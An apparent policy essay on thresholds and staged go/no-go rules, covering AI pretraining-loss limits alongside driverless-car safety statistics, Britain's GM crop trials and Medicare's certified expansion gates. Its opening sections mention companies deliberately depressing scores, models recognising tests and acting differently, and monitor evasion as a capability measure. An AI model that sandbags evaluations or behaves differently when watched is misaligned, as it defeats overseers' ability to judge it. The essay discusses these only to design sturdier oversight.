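People who face a target often find ways to improve the number without improving what it stands for, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. AI companies usually want high scores, which attract customers, but under a capability limit, a company close to the threshold would want its model to look weaker than it is.

Loss is fairly easy to distort. Kaplan points out that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by leaving the kind of code that the test contains out of pretraining and teaching it in a later phase. oaoage adds that changing the test's format can also change the loss. A company could do this unintentionally, since a team choosing between two equally good training plans has a reason to prefer the one that scores worse.

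Stein-Perlman considers loss very easy to game for the same reason. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, although he agrees that a company could easily sabotage its own score if it wanted to. Kaplan thinks that manipulating a capability index would cost a company more. That seems right for published scores, because deliberately doing badly on dozens of benchmarks would put off customers, but less so for private tests that only a regulator sees. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which weakens any criterion that depends on a test.

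### Comparing one company with another

Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a piece of code equally well, each with a total loss of 700 across all the tokens. The company that splits the code into 1,000 tokens reports an average loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,250 reports 0.56. If both companies had to stop when their reported loss fell below 0.68, only the second would have to stop.

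Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day OpenAI published its proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this isn't difficult. They are right about this part of the problem, because dividing the total of 700 by the number of characters in the code would give both companies the same result.

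The test text is harder to fix. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is more predictable. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves. Comparing slopes still requires care, because a company that splits the same text into more tokens reports smaller changes in loss. In the example above, an improvement that lowers the first company's loss by 0.10 lowers the rival's by 0.08.

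A shared text would solve this only while it stayed secret, since any company that got hold of it could train on it or avoid training on anything like it. An outside body could keep the text and run the tests, but companies would then have to give that body access to unreleased models.

Some of the same doubts apply within a single company. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small.

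### How much warning loss gives

Loss is available earlier than most measures of ability. Researchers can track it during pretraining and forecast it from smaller runs, while a capability index requires a finished model. The public sees loss figures much later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 published figures for METR and found that the trend changed in February 2026, which people outside the company could not see until November.

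The best fit is two straight lines. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This greatly changes when a limit has to take effect. The lead-time rule from the Thames plan applies here too, but developers have to add the lead-time allowance instead of subtracting it, because loss falls as models improve.

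Suppose developers agree on a limit of 0.70 and need six months to prepare, for example to build and check a better monitor. At the old rate, they should start when loss reaches 0.70 + (0.022 × 0.5), or about 0.71. At the new rate, they should start when it reaches 0.70 + (0.156 × 0.5), or about 0.78.

OpenAI has already passed 0.78. Its loss was about 0.76 when its models began to solve open maths problems. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. If the companies had set their trigger at 0.71 based on the old trend, they would have had less than four weeks' warning instead of six months. A trigger at 0.78 would come too early if the old rate returned, because preparations would start about three and a half years before the limit.

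The new rate is based on a few models and less than a year of data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that it applied two years of research at once when it fixed the problem. If so, loss would stop falling so fast once OpenAI had used up that backlog of research. This is plausible, and METR's analysis has too few data points to rule it out. But Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, and loss could then fall even faster.

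As with London's flood defences, the earlier trigger makes sense for preparations such as designing a monitor, which cost much less than a pause in training. There is less reason to start the pause itself early.

### Using several measures

Both companies accept that no single number is enough. Pachocki's limits would use "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and Kaplan wants to combine measures of general ability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's earlier publication *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute between uses.

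Measures of how much research AI systems lead are closer to the worry behind pacing, which is that AI systems will build their successors without effective human control. They are also harder to define. Two companies would have to agree on what counts as research led by AI before they could compare their shares of it.

Averaging everything into one score can hide the ability that matters. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the public index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but the Claude model led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. For a rule about AI research, software engineering would probably matter more than the overall score.

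It is usually better to keep the measures separate and decide in advance how they combine. Suppose a policy has three measures with independent errors, each of which flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If any one flag triggers a hold, the policy catches 99 per cent of dangerous models but also holds back 27 per cent of harmless ones. If a hold requires all three flags, the policy holds back only one harmless model in a thousand but misses almost half of the dangerous ones.

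In practice the errors would overlap, since a model that can fool one test can often fool another, so the differences would be smaller. The rule that any one measure is enough also makes gaming harder, because a company would have to keep every number on the right side of its threshold. The rule's false alarms are easier to accept if crossing one threshold leads first to a closer examination, and then to a hold only if the examination confirms the danger.

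## Setting the threshold and the standard of proof

Moving a threshold, like changing the number of warnings needed for a hold, makes either false goes or false no-goes less likely and the other more likely. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be and on who has the burden of proof when there is too little evidence to tell.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous, G the cost of a false go and N the cost of a false no-go. Advancing has an expected cost of p × G, because it is a mistake only if the product is dangerous. Holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. Advancing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

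p < N / (N + G)

If a false go and a false no-go are equally bad, the policy should advance whenever the product is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If a false go is nine times as bad, the policy should advance only when the probability of danger is below 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, below 1 per cent.

Suppose harmless AI models score 40 on average on a test of dangerous capabilities, and dangerous ones score 60. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and one model in ten is dangerous. If the policy holds back every model that scores above a threshold, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is 50 + 5 × ln(9N/G), where ln is the natural logarithm, N is the cost of holding back a harmless model, and G is the cost of releasing a dangerous one.

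| Cost of a false go | Best threshold | Share of dangerous models that advance | Share of harmless models that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false no-go | 61 | 54% | 2% |
| 9 times as high | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 times as high | 38 | 1% | 58% |

The test is the same in every row, so two people who want thresholds of 38 and 61 may disagree only about how bad a mistake would be. A more precise test would bring their thresholds closer together. With a standard deviation of 5, the three thresholds would all lie between 47 and 53, and the strictest would hold back 8 per cent of harmless models instead of 58 per cent.

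The people who set thresholds rarely feel the harm from a false go and a false no-go equally. A regulator who approves a harmful drug has to face its victims, while the families of patients who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that it would have helped. A company earns money from a false go and often pays for only part of the harm. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too strict and companies a reason to be too lax. Publishing the assumed harm from each error makes either bias easier to spot. A working retreat branch also lowers G, because retreating ends the harm, and this justifies a looser threshold.

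### How much a clean record proves

Whoever sets a threshold should check that the planned evidence could meet it. If a bad event happens at a rate of r per trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which there would be no bad events in n trials only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

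California requires 50,000 miles of driving in each testing phase. Even if a driverless car completed them without crashing, the result would rule out only crash rates above one per 16,700 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 13,000 miles a year would crash about every 15 months.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so it takes far longer to show that driverless cars cause no more of them than human drivers do. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

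Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far. Its safety analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, and it drove mostly in cities, whereas the human figure covers all American roads.

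Injury rates can be tested much sooner than death rates. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the RAND study, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A policy could therefore set an early threshold for injuries and a later one for deaths, much as the WHO accepted a fall in severe malaria before it had final figures on mortality.

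The same rule applies to AI models. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 10 million similar tasks a day would produce up to 30,000 failures. The bound also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

Testers can learn more from each trial by making conditions harsher than in real use. Raybould (2006), in *Problem formulation and hypothesis testing for environmental risk assessments*, recommends this for crops that carry a gene for an insecticide. Researchers first expose harmless insects in the laboratory to more of the insecticide than they would ever meet in a field. If the insects survive, harm in the field is very unlikely. If some die, the researchers run more realistic tests to see whether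 the crop would cause significant harm in the field.

Suppose harsh conditions make failure 100 times as likely. Then 3,000 trials without a failure under those conditions put the upper bound for normal use at one failure per 100,000. The same result under normal conditions would put it at one per 1,000. Karnofsky's "limit evals" for AI follow similar reasoning. However, it is easier to be sure that a dose is higher than any in the field than that an AI test is harder than anything a malicious user will try.

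### Shown to be safe, or not shown to be harmful

Suppose a city will tolerate one crash per 100,000 miles from driverless cars. It could require a company to show that its cars crash less often than that, or it could allow the cars unless someone shows that they crash more often. The table applies both standards at 95 per cent confidence.

| Evidence | Plausible crash rate | Must be shown to be safe | Must not be shown to be harmful |
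|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes in 50,000 miles | At most 1 per 16,700 miles | No-go | Go |
| No crashes in 500,000 miles | At most 1 per 167,000 miles | Go | Go |
| 15 crashes in 500,000 miles | At least 1 per 54,000 miles | No-go | No-go |

The two standards give the same answer when there is plenty of data, but when there is little, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The choice of standard therefore affects how much data people collect. If the city admits any car not shown to be harmful, a company does best with a trial too small to detect harm, but if the company must show that its cars are safe, it has a reason to run a large trial.

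Anyone who demands proof of safety also needs to state a tolerable rate of harm, because no trial can prove that a risk is zero. Squire, in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, recalls a colleague making this point to a committee of the Scottish Parliament. People call a food safe when tests have found no harm under the conditions tested, so an opponent can always ask for another test.

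European assessments of genetically modified (GM) crops use both difference and equivalence tests. *Assessment of genetically modified cotton GHB614 × T304‐40 × GHB119 × COT102* describes field trials in which researchers grew the GM cotton beside a close non-GM relative and three commercial varieties. They used the difference test to look for evidence that the GM cotton differed from its relative, and the equivalence test to look for evidence that it was similar enough to the commercial varieties. The equivalence test had four possible outcomes, ranging from equivalence to non-equivalence. A small, noisy trial may find no difference, but it is also unlikely to establish equivalence, so the applicant can't benefit from weak data.

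### Looking at the data more than once

These confidence levels hold only if people look at the data once, at a time chosen beforehand. Suppose a regulator reviews a harmless product every year for five years and withdraws it as soon as all the data so far suggest harm at the 5 per cent significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent, almost three times what the regulator intended. It would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent, if each review used entirely new data, but the reviews share data, so their errors overlap.

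Statisticians correct for this with stopping boundaries, which set a stricter significance level for each look so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same level at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed levels that start extremely strict and relax as data accumulate.

| Look | False alarms so far without correction | Pocock's level | O'Brien and Fleming's level |
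|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to act early, but a result that is significant at 3 per cent on the last look doesn't meet it. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary almost rules out acting on the first look and leaves the last one close to an ordinary test. A policy can use different boundaries for different branches, such as a loose one for retreating and a strict one for advancing if a needless pause would do little harm. The designers have to choose the boundaries before they see any data.

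Repeated attempts at a test can cause false goes in the same way. Suppose a test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, and a developer may submit a model five times. If the errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. The criteria should therefore limit the number of attempts and specify how failed attempts count.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

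In the late 1990s seed companies wanted to sell British farmers GM beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive powerful weedkillers. A farmer could spray the growing crop and kill almost every other plant in the field. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, was concerned about the effect on farmland wildlife. Many farmland birds eat weed seeds or the insects that live on weeds, and their numbers had been falling for years.

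In 1998 the government agreed to test the crops on working farms. Firbank and Forcella (2000) reported in *Science* that commercial growing would have to wait until the trials were over.

The researchers split each field in two, with the GM crop on one half and a conventional variety on the other. The farmer treated each half with its own weedkillers. Because the halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, any consistent difference between them probably came from the crop and how the farmer managed it. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, calculated that about 60 fields per crop over three years would be enough. The spring-sown crops had more than three times as many replicates as any of 82 comparable earlier experiments. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, which reuses the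 data, lists 66 fields of beet, 66 of spring oilseed rape and 55 of maize.

In *Farm Scale Evaluations of spring-sown genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, Rothery, Perry and Clark later checked how large a difference the trials could detect. Of the 531 published analyses, 40 per cent had more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference, such as 150 beetles on one half of the field and 100 on the other. With a third fewer fields, only about half as many analyses would have met that standard. In the other 60 per cent, a 1.5-fold difference had at least a one-in-five chance of being missed, so a finding of "no significant difference" was fairly weak evidence of safety.

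### A hypothesis without a level of harm

In July 2000, with the first full season's crops in the ground, the MP Jackie Ballard asked how the government would judge whether a GM crop had succeeded. The minister, Michael Meacher, answered with the trial's null hypothesis, that GM and conventional crop management did not differ significantly in their effect on biodiversity. He also listed the indicators, from weed seeds in the soil to slugs, beetles and butterflies, each of which the researchers would test separately (Hansard, 2000). A subgroup of the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the government's expert panel on GM organisms, was still considering the criteria for judging the results.

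The null hypothesis specified which comparison the researchers would make, but not how large a difference would be too large. Statistical significance can't determine that, because it depends partly on the number of fields. Even a trivial difference would be significant in a huge trial, and a small trial could miss a serious loss of wildlife. Testing more indicators also produces more false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, 531 analyses would produce about 27 on average even if the two halves of every field were identical.

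The government could have set a criterion that matched what the trial could detect. For example, a crop might pass if the ratio of weed seeds in the GM half to those in the conventional half had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above two-thirds, and fail if the interval was entirely below it. If the interval included two-thirds, the government would ask for more fields. Ecologists could have estimated how losing a third of the seeds would affect farmland birds, but ministers would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

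In September 2001 another advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, said the trials should not decide the matter alone. According to Farmers Weekly's *Farm-scale GM trials not enough* (2001), it wanted the government to consider ethical, strategic and economic questions as well. This was reasonable, since trials that measure effects on wildlife can't answer those questions. But it also meant that, halfway through the trials, nobody could say what result would lead to a go decision.

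### The results and the banned weedkiller

The researchers published the results for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003. GM beet and oilseed rape reduced biodiversity in and around the fields, while GM maize increased it. Walgate pointed out in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that the findings were more about weedkillers than genetic modification.

Squire, who worked on the trials, explains why the crops differed. Farmers spray conventional beet and oilseed rape mostly around sowing time, so weeds that come up later can still produce seed. The weedkillers used with the GM crops killed those later weeds. In maize, the conventional weedkillers, called triazines, were so effective that the GM half ended up with more weeds. The differences carried through to the insects that eat weeds and to their predators.

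But the European Union was phasing out atrazine, the main triazine, so the trial had compared GM maize with a farming method that would soon be illegal. A milder herbicide might leave more weeds than the GM crop. On 5 March 2004 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting until researchers had tested the maize again (BioCentury, *U.K. releases anti-GMO report*, 2004).

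The day before, Perry, Firbank and colleagues (2004) had published *Ban on triazine herbicides likely to reduce but not negate relative benefits*, a reanalysis of the maize fields. They found that the conventional weedkillers other than atrazine still reduced weeds more than the GM regime did. ACRE read the paper more cautiously. Its *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004) described the effects of the two regimes as similar and accepted that ACRE needed more information. John Whittingdale, the opposition spokesman, objected that too few fields had gone without atrazine to settle the question.

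These positions differ mainly on the burden of proof. ACRE had advised in January that growing beet and oilseed rape as in the trials would harm the environment. It said the maize results "did not show evidence" of adverse effects, according to 4NI's *Experts warn over commercial use of GM crops*. Maize passed because the trials had not shown it to be harmful, while the MPs wanted it shown to be safe compared with the farming that would follow the ban. If the government had chosen a standard of proof in 1998, and said what would happen if the comparison crop's weedkiller was no longer available, it could have planned enough atrazine-free fields to meet that standard.

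### The decision and the withdrawal

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced on 9 March 2004 that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU under the weedkiller regime used in the trials. It would accept the maize in principle, with conditions (Hansard, 2004). Farmers would have to grow the maize as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The companies holding the EU consent would have to monitor how weedkiller use on conventional maize changed, and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the consent after October 2006.

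The Environmental Audit Committee complained that ministers had ignored its objections. It also wanted future trials to last at least four years. ACRE replied that long trials were unnecessary because the government could revoke a consent at any time and take the seed off the market. This argument concerns how much harm a false go would do, and it is fair for maize, which has no wild relatives in Britain and rarely survives the winter there. It would be weaker for oilseed rape, which can persist in fields and on roadsides for years.

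Beckett expected no commercial planting before spring 2005, which left at most two growing seasons before the consent expired. On 31 March 2004 Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, gave up its plans, so nobody used the one go decision the trials had produced. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the company blamed government constraints for making the crop "economically non-viable".

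Beckett also told Parliament that the trial crops that were best and worst for the environment were both conventional. A limit on wildlife loss for every crop might therefore have ruled out conventional maize before GM beet. The government had far less control over conventional farming, so it applied the stricter test to the new technology. The Environmental Audit Committee asked for guidelines on what evidence would demonstrate harm and for benchmarks for agriculture generally. By then, ACRE had set up a subgroup to look at the wider issues.

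Raybould, who worked for the seed and pesticide company Syngenta, thought the trials were based on a confused idea of what needed protecting. Farmers try to get rid of weeds, so it was unclear why fewer weeds should count as damage. He argues that science can't determine what harm is unacceptable, and that policymakers have to define it before researchers design tests. His employer had an interest in fewer tests, but he is right that the definition should come first. Britain had a defensible reason to protect weeds, because birds depend on them, but it never specified how many weeds were enough.

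### What experts think about AI thresholds

AI policy has a similar gap. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part in the autumn of 2024.

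Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set one (1.54). They also wanted thresholds to come with a justification (1.42) and to allow for uncertainty (1.38). They opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They only moderately supported expressing thresholds as numbers (0.62), and almost a third were neutral.

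Views on what should happen after a threshold is crossed depended on the kind of threshold. A *red line* is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while a *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

| What the model crosses | Proposed response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A red line | Pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| A capability threshold, without adequate safeguards | Pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
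| A risk threshold | Examine the model further before release | 1.49 |
| A risk threshold | Forbid release under a strict rule | 0.00 |

Schuett and colleagues attribute the zero mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts were about as worried about the tests behind capability thresholds (1.21) as about risk estimates (1.23). The support for pausing at a red line also follows partly from its definition, since a red line is already unacceptable. Deciding which capabilities should count as red lines is harder.

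The experts gave similar, lukewarm support to three ways of choosing a tolerable level of risk: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were more positive about dividing risks into three zones, as other industries do (0.90). Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, and those below a lower limit need no further action. In between, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This rule deliberately treats a false go as worse than a false no-go, but regulators or companies would still have to define "grossly" as a number.

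The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Fewer than half of those invited replied, many came from the OECD's own network, and the survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Respondents also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for a given capability (1.13), so a company might not know what to do next even if it measured a threshold perfectly.

*AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes starting with imperfect thresholds. Experts would agree on interim limits, as they have in radiology and food safety, and refine them as evidence improves. This avoids waiting indefinitely for perfect ones, but interim limits still need a rule for models that have had little testing.

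Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a rule borrowed from banking regulation, where riskier assets require more capital. A less-tested model would need larger safety buffers, such as tighter network isolation, slower deployment or more audits. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer by degrees instead of all at once. Mehta measures testing in expert hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With his illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only query the model count as 200, while the same hours with full access to its internals count as 1,000.

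Hours measure effort, however, and a developer could add to the total by repeating tests the model already passes. Mehta would discount duplicated work, so someone has to judge which tests were new.

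## Deciding who judges the results and how far the rule binds them

Even with a precise threshold, someone has to decide whether a test counts, whether a trial was large enough and whether the result meets the criteria. A staged policy should name that person or body in advance and say whether anyone may overrule them.

### Automatic, certified and discretionary gates

At an *automatic gate*, the result triggers the next step without anyone's approval. A *certified gate* opens only if an independent officer confirms that the evidence meets the criteria. At a *discretionary gate*, a minister or agency reviews the evidence and may decide against what it suggests.

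An automatic gate is the most credible of the three, because officials can't quietly change their minds and lobbyists have nobody to persuade when the result comes in. It is also the least adaptable when something unexpected happens. If the Bank of England had bound itself to raise interest rates as soon as unemployment fell to 7 per cent, it would have had to raise them in spring 2014, more than three years before it judged a rise necessary.

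Legislators can still dismantle an automatic gate. The US health reform of 2010 set up a board to restrain spending on Medicare. According to the text of the law published by Justia, the board had to propose cuts of a set minimum size if the programme's chief actuary found that spending was growing too fast. The cuts would take effect unless Congress replaced them. Spending grew too slowly to trigger this process, and no president appointed anyone to the board. Congress abolished it in 2018.

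Automatic cuts can also fall on programmes that nobody meant to cut. The Congressional Budget Office (2023), which advises Congress on the cost of laws, notes that across-the-board cuts under a 2011 budget law took $590 million in 2020 from a federal centre that looks for ways to save money on health care.

Discretion is worth having if officials correct more mistakes than they make. Suppose the written criteria give the wrong answer in one case out of ten, and an official who can overrule them catches half of those errors. That improves 5 per cent of all decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the power improves the policy only if the official wrongly overrules fewer than one in 18 of the correct results. If the criteria are wrong in three cases out of ten and the official still catches half of the errors, the limit rises to about one in five.

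Discretion is therefore more justified where the measures are poor, as they are for AI. But poor measures also make it easier for an official to hide a bad reason for overruling them.

A certified gate is a compromise in which the officer answers a narrow question, usually a numerical one, and the minister keeps the wider decision. The minister can decline to advance after a favourable certificate but can't advance without one. This makes mistaken decisions to advance rarer and mistaken decisions not to advance more common, so it suits steps that would be hard to reverse.

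### The Medicare Innovation Center

The centre that lost $590 million is the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, which Congress created in 2010. It is part of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It receives about $10 billion a decade to test new ways of paying for and organising care. One scheme pays home-care agencies more if they perform better than others in their state.

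The text of the law is in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*. The health secretary may extend a scheme, including to the whole country, only if it passes three tests:

- The secretary determines that the expansion should reduce spending without reducing the quality of care, or improve quality without increasing spending.
- The chief actuary of CMS certifies that the expansion would reduce net programme spending, or at least not increase it.
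- The secretary determines that the expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

A scheme doesn't have to pay for itself at the start, but once testing has begun, the secretary must end or modify it unless it is on course to meet a similar standard. The actuary must certify the part about spending. CMS must also publish an evaluation of every scheme. Nobody can go to court to challenge the choice of schemes or a decision to expand or stop one, so the actuary is the main check on the secretary.

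The chief actuary works inside the agency, but its head can remove him only for cause, which helps protect him from pressure to withhold his estimates. In 2004, the health department's inspector general found that the agency's previous head had threatened to punish the chief actuary of the time if he gave Congress his cost estimates for a Medicare drug bill, which were higher than the official ones.

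### What the centre cost

The Congressional Budget Office originally expected the centre to save money. As late as 2016, in testimony to the House Budget Committee, it forecast savings of about $34 billion over the following ten years. In 2023 it reviewed the published evaluations and found that the centre had raised federal spending in its first decade. The table compares that finding with a forecast for the same years that uses the office's 2010 method.

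| 2011–2020 | Forecast | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the schemes | $7.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Reduction in spending on care | $10.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Net effect on federal spending | $2.8 billion saved | $5.4 billion added |

The centre had started 49 schemes with published evaluations. Six produced statistically significant savings, and the chief actuary and the secretary certified four for expansion. CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications* lists the four: a scheme for groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for a patient's costs, a diabetes prevention programme, the home-care scheme, and a requirement for prior approval of routine ambulance trips.

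The Congressional Budget Office gives three reasons for its mistake. It had assumed the centre would keep finding successful schemes at a steady rate, but certifications became rarer after the first two. Nearly all the schemes were voluntary, so hospitals and doctors could join the ones that would pay them more and leave those that cost them money. Many schemes also ran in the same hospitals at once, with conflicting incentives.

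### Whether the gate was too strict

Few schemes were expanded, mostly because few worked. Only two schemes with significant savings failed to get a certificate, and the larger of them had saved about $0.3 billion. The four certified schemes reduced net spending by $2.6 billion over the decade, while the others increased it by $8 billion. A looser certification rule would probably have let through more of the schemes that increased spending.

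The gate may still have produced some false no-goes. The law also allows expansion of a scheme that improves care at no extra cost, and the Congressional Budget Office did not examine quality. Some schemes may also have saved money in trials too small to show statistically significant savings. The law requires only that the secretary expect a good result and that the actuary certify the effect on spending, and it sets no threshold for statistical significance.

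At least one go decision may also have been wrong. The actuary certified the diabetes programme in 2016, after a trial that had saved about $10 million in three years. By 2021 fewer than 5,000 people had taken part in the expanded version, and evaluators found no evidence that it saved Medicare anything. One such error among 49 schemes would not be surprising, because even if none of them had any effect, about one would appear to save money by luck at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

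Most of the loss came from the testing. Officials must "terminate or modify" a failing scheme, so they can keep modifying it, which amounts to a hold with no time limit. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the centre could save more if it ended unsuccessful schemes sooner after their interim evaluations.

Ten years is also a short time to judge the centre, because it pays for each test once and a certified scheme can save money for decades. The Congressional Budget Office projected that the centre would increase spending by another $1.3 billion between 2021 and 2030 but would be saving money each year by 2031.

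### A certificate based on weak statistics

In 2026 CMS expanded another scheme, for hip and knee replacements, which it had tested in selected cities from 2016 to 2024. Medicare sets a target price for the operation and the 90 days of care that follow. A hospital that spends less can earn a bonus if its quality is good enough, and one that spends more may have to pay back part of the difference.

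A strict stopping rule might have ended this scheme early. According to HFMA (2026), an association of hospital finance managers, the scheme made small and statistically insignificant savings for four years, then lost a lot of money in its fifth, during the pandemic. CMS changed the scheme and extended it for three years. It then saved $112.7 million in the next two periods that CMS evaluated, without lowering quality.

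When CMS (2026) announced the expansion on 31 July, it called the programme "proven". The chief actuary was more careful in *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion* (Spitalnic, 2026). He reports that the trial cut spending per operation by 3.4 per cent, with a p-value of 0.12. If the scheme had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12 per cent of the time. The trial also over-represented expensive cities, where hospitals had more to cut. When his office reweighted the data to represent the whole country, the estimated saving fell to 1.6 per cent and the p-value rose to 0.47.

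Spitalnic certified the scheme anyway, mainly because of the way it sets prices. Each hospital's target price is up to 2 per cent below the average past cost of an operation, depending on its quality score, and the average discount is about 1.3 per cent. After allowing for forecasting errors and caps on what hospitals can gain or lose, he calculated that hospitals would owe Medicare 0.6 per cent of spending even if none changed how they treated patients. He then only had to find that the scheme was unlikely to make care more expensive. Similar schemes had also reduced the cost of care, although some had paid out more in bonuses than they saved.

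This is a reasonable reading of the law, under which the test is whether spending would rise, but it means that a scheme can pass by paying hospitals less. The American Hospital Association (2026) complained about this in June, arguing that hospitals in earlier schemes had already made most of the savings they could, so compulsory participation would amount to a permanent cut in their payments. Its members have an interest in higher payments, but Spitalnic agrees that much of the potential saving may already have been made.

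The hospitals wanted a voluntary scheme, which would have weakened the case for the certificate. CMS kept the scheme compulsory for most hospitals but delayed the start from October 2027 to January 2028 to give them time to prepare. CMS expects to save about $725 million, according to the National Law Review's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Finalize Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement* (2026).

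The certificate covers only the design that Spitalnic examined. If CMS changes the discounts or the caps, or if new evidence would alter his assumptions, the certificate no longer applies and the scheme needs a new assessment. CMS also limited its proposal to what had been tested, as California does with its driverless-car permits. AAHKS's *CMS' New CJR-X Model, Proposed Changes to TEAM Model* (2026), a summary for hip and knee surgeons, explains that CMS left out independent surgical centres because the trial had not included them.

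The timing and duration are weaker points. The published certificate is dated 21 August, three weeks after the final rule, though the actuary may have signed an earlier version. A certificate is more convincing if the public can read it before the decision that depends on it. The expanded scheme also has no end date. HFMA reports that one commenter called this unlawful, but a court may never hear the argument because the law bars courts from reviewing how long a scheme lasts.

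### Who defines the question

An independent officer may still have to answer a question that someone else has framed. For example, a programme that prevents disease may increase Medicare's costs by helping people live longer. Conway, then one of the most senior officials at CMS, wrote in a memo to Spitalnic that the agency had decided not to count these costs when it assessed a programme's effect on spending.

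The decision is easy to defend, because the alternative would penalise a programme for keeping patients alive. But it changed what the certificate meant, and it came from the agency that runs the schemes. The definition would have carried more weight if Congress had written it into the law alongside the test.

A similar dispute has begun over Medicaid. From January 2027, state experiments with that programme will also need the chief actuary's certificate that they do not raise federal spending. This requires comparing spending with a baseline, and whoever chooses the baseline can decide many cases before the actuary sees them. In June CMS (2026) published guidance on how it intends to make the comparison. Georgetown CCF's *Trump Administration Issues Section 1115 Medicaid Waiver Financing Guidance* (2026) objects that the guidance goes much further than the law, which it says only wrote a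 long-standing policy into statute and added the certificate.

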